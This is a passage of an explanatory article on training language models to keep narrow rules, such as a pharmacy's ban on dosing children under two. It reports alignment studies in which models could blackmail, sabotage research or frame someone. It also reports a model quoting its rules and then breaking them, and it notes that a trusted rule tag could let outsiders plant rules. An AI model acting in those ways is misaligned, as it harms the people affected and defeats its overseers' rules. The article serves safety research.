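The model would have to learn through training that a tag means "this is a rule", as it did with the reliable tag. For the pharmacy, the developer could write 200 practice policies, each as a short document separate from the dialogues. Half would have the rule tag, and the dialogues would follow them. The other half would have a different tag, for proposals that the pharmacy rejected, and the dialogues would contradict them. Some of the policies tagged as rules would have to cover rare cases that go against the majority pattern. Otherwise the model might learn only that the tag accompanies common behaviour.

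The developer could then add a new tagged statement, "Give no dose for a child under two", and test whether the model follows it more often than an untagged version. The 20 refusals alone could not teach the model what the tag means. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of digits, the effect required at least about 50 pairs of aliases and meanings, and it grew as they added more pairs.

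A discounting loss could undermine this training. If the program drops the surprising dialogues that follow the tagged policies, the remaining dialogues follow the majority pattern, and the tag no longer predicts what the model has to do. In the alias experiment, the tag had no effect of its own when it was right only half the time. The practice dialogues would therefore need the ordinary log loss or the protections described earlier.

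A trusted tag is also dangerous if it is wrong. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. Anyone who can write the tag could plant a rule, so the developer would have to remove the tag from all outside text. No published experiment appears to have trained such a tag for rules of behaviour, and the effect with aliases was small, so developers have reason not to rely on a tag alone.

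### Examples that include the reason

A more common approach is to explain the rule in ordinary language. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared examples with and without good explanations. Their tests placed the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

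They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. For a second dataset, they generated replies using an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant also behaved well in this dataset, but it explained why more often. In a third dataset, which contained no such situations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

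| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The explanations were part of the replies the user would see, not hidden reasoning. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had revised each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that revision the rate was 19%. The revision may have improved the replies in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons.

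A reason can help a model apply a rule to new cases, but it often doesn't show exactly where the rule stops. "Small children process medicines differently" supports refusing to give a dose for a child of 14 months, but it applies almost as well to a child of 25 months, for whom the pharmacy does give doses. The developer would still need examples on both sides of the age limit. The tests by Kutasov and colleagues concern serious misconduct, where a precise limit like this doesn't matter, so the results may not apply to the pharmacy rule.

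### Training on the written rules

Before fine-tuning a model, developers can also train it on documents that set out the rules. According to Baines and colleagues, a separate group led by Li first showed in 2026 that this can improve behaviour in cases that fine-tuning doesn't cover. The benefit was fragile in Baines and colleagues' own stress test.

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's main document of this kind. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic writes that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process". This describes Anthropic's practice but doesn't measure the result.

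Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as conversations. But after this training, the model still answered differently when they asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believes.

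OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action. The model did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled those documents. When tested as an agent, it did no better on average than models trained on documents about misbehaving AIs or on neither kind of document.

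The two results are compatible. OpenAI's documents contained stories about good choices but did not state OpenAI's own rules, and OpenAI left out safety training afterwards to isolate the documents' effect. Still, both companies tested their own models, mostly with their own methods, and Anthropic's positive result comes from only a few kinds of scenario.

### Reasoning about a rule before answering

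In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before it answers. The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show a model the policy text along with each request, and collect its reasoning and answers. Discard the poor ones, then remove the policy text from the examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
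4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the policy scores the answers.

The model that discards poor examples in the second step can also read the policy. It judges answers by the policy rather than by the loss of the model in training, so it could keep a refusal even when that loss is high.

OpenAI's stated aim is to make models safer without making them refuse harmless requests. Its o1 model did better on both counts than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024. However, o1 differed from those models in other ways, including general reasoning ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy training contributed.

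Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied the method in smaller models trained on other models' reasoning. These models could reason about safety and still give unsafe answers. Internally, the unsafe answers resembled those of the original model more than the safe answers did, which suggests that training had not fully replaced the old behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

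The pharmacy could use a simpler version, in which every reply starts by stating the patient's age and whether it is under two. A refusal would begin "The child is 14 months old, which is under two, so I can't recommend a dose", and a dosing reply would begin "The child is four, which is not under two, so give". The first difference the model has to learn is then the result of comparing the age with the limit, and the model also learns to make that comparison from thousands of dosing replies.

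After the words "is under two, so", nearly all the training examples continue with a refusal, and examples that give ordinary doses no longer counteract the rule there. With refusals in the majority, even training with a linear loss would eventually favour them, though it would still be slow to learn "I" if the model initially gave that word a low probability.

All this assumes that the model works out the age correctly and acts on what it has written, but it may not. In one of Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

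### A separate test for each rule

Average accuracy would hardly show that the pharmacy model had lost its rule. Suppose the model answers 98.0% of ordinary customer questions correctly, including all those about children under two, which make up 0.2% of the total. If it then starts giving a dose for every such child, its accuracy falls to 97.8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.4 percentage points, twice the effect of losing the rule.

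The rule therefore needs its own test questions and its own score. If the model refuses correctly on all of 300 different questions about children under two, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of questions of that kind. With only 20 questions, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level. The questions should be phrased in different ways and include near misses, which are similar questions to which the rule doesn't apply.

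| What the question tests | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| The plain rule | How much paracetamol can I give my 14-month-old? | Refusal |
| Informal spelling | 14mo fever how much calpol | Refusal |
| An instruction | Write a dosing schedule for my son, who is 20 months old. | Refusal |
| An age in an earlier message | How much ibuprofen would she need? | Refusal |
| An age just over the limit | What is the dose for a child of 25 months? | Dose |
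| A misleading number | We moved here 14 months ago. What dose does my six-year-old need? | Dose |

Each row should have its own score, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on the first four rows. OpenAI's tests of deliberative alignment likewise included XSTest, a set of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

Jia and Wu's method adds another check, which is to change one feature while keeping the correct answer the same. If all 20 training refusals happened to mention paracetamol, the developer could replace it with ibuprofen in the test questions. If the refusals had a visible tag, the developer could remove it, or add it to a question about an adult. A sharp change in the model's answers would show that it had learned the accompanying feature instead of the age limit.

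Someone who has not seen the training dialogues should write the test questions, and the developer should keep those questions out of training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on situations designed to resemble their test, scores on the test improved but scores on a broader assessment did not. They say direct training may still be reasonable for narrow behavioural problems, and the same may hold for a narrow rule, but the developer then needs new questions to measure its effect.

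OpenAI tests whether its models comply with its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave, using prompts that each target one clause. It reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise since GPT-4o is expected, because the document has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. A model can also lose a single rule with little effect on its overall rate. If 100 clauses had equal weight, a model that always broke one could still score 99%.

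### Enforcing a rule while the model is running

A few rules are important and precise enough to enforce with a separate program. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a mixture of background values and "explicit, legible rules", and the pharmacy's age limit is one of the rules. The program would check each reply before the customer sees it. If the reply contained a dose and the patient was under two, the program would replace it with a referral to a pharmacist. If the conversation didn't give the patient's age, the program would ask for it.

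Comparing the child's age with two takes one line of code, but finding the age in a conversation requires a classifier, perhaps a small language model. The developer can train the classifier on a dataset in which half of the examples concern children under two, so these cases are no longer rare. If the developer instead trained it on the original 10,000 dialogues with the same noise-tolerant method, it could fail to learn from the same 20 examples as the main model.

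Suppose that when a child is under two, the main model gives a dose 30% of the time and the check misses the case 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, carers receive a dose in only 1.5% of these cases. But both might misread "14mo", and in the worst case the model fails whenever the check does, which raises the figure to 5%. The developer should therefore test the two together on difficult wording.

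False alarms are a bigger problem for rules that rarely apply. Among 10,000 questions, 20 concern children under two, and a check that catches 95% of them identifies 19. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980, that adds about 100 customers with ordinary questions, and only about one alert in six is correct. Asking these customers to confirm the patient's age would do much less harm than refusing to answer.

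Another option is to generate several answers and choose the safest. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request and picked the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. Across three sets of harmful requests, this cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average. It also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The method makes refusals more likely but can't guarantee one, because all eight answers may break the rule.

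A check outside the model keeps working even if later fine-tuning erases the rule from the model's parameters, but it can also hide the fact that the rule is gone. The developer should run the rule's test both with and without the check, and record how often the check replaces a reply. If it replaced two replies last month and 15 this month, with a similar number of questions about small children, the model has probably begun to lose the rule, even if no customer has received a wrong dose.
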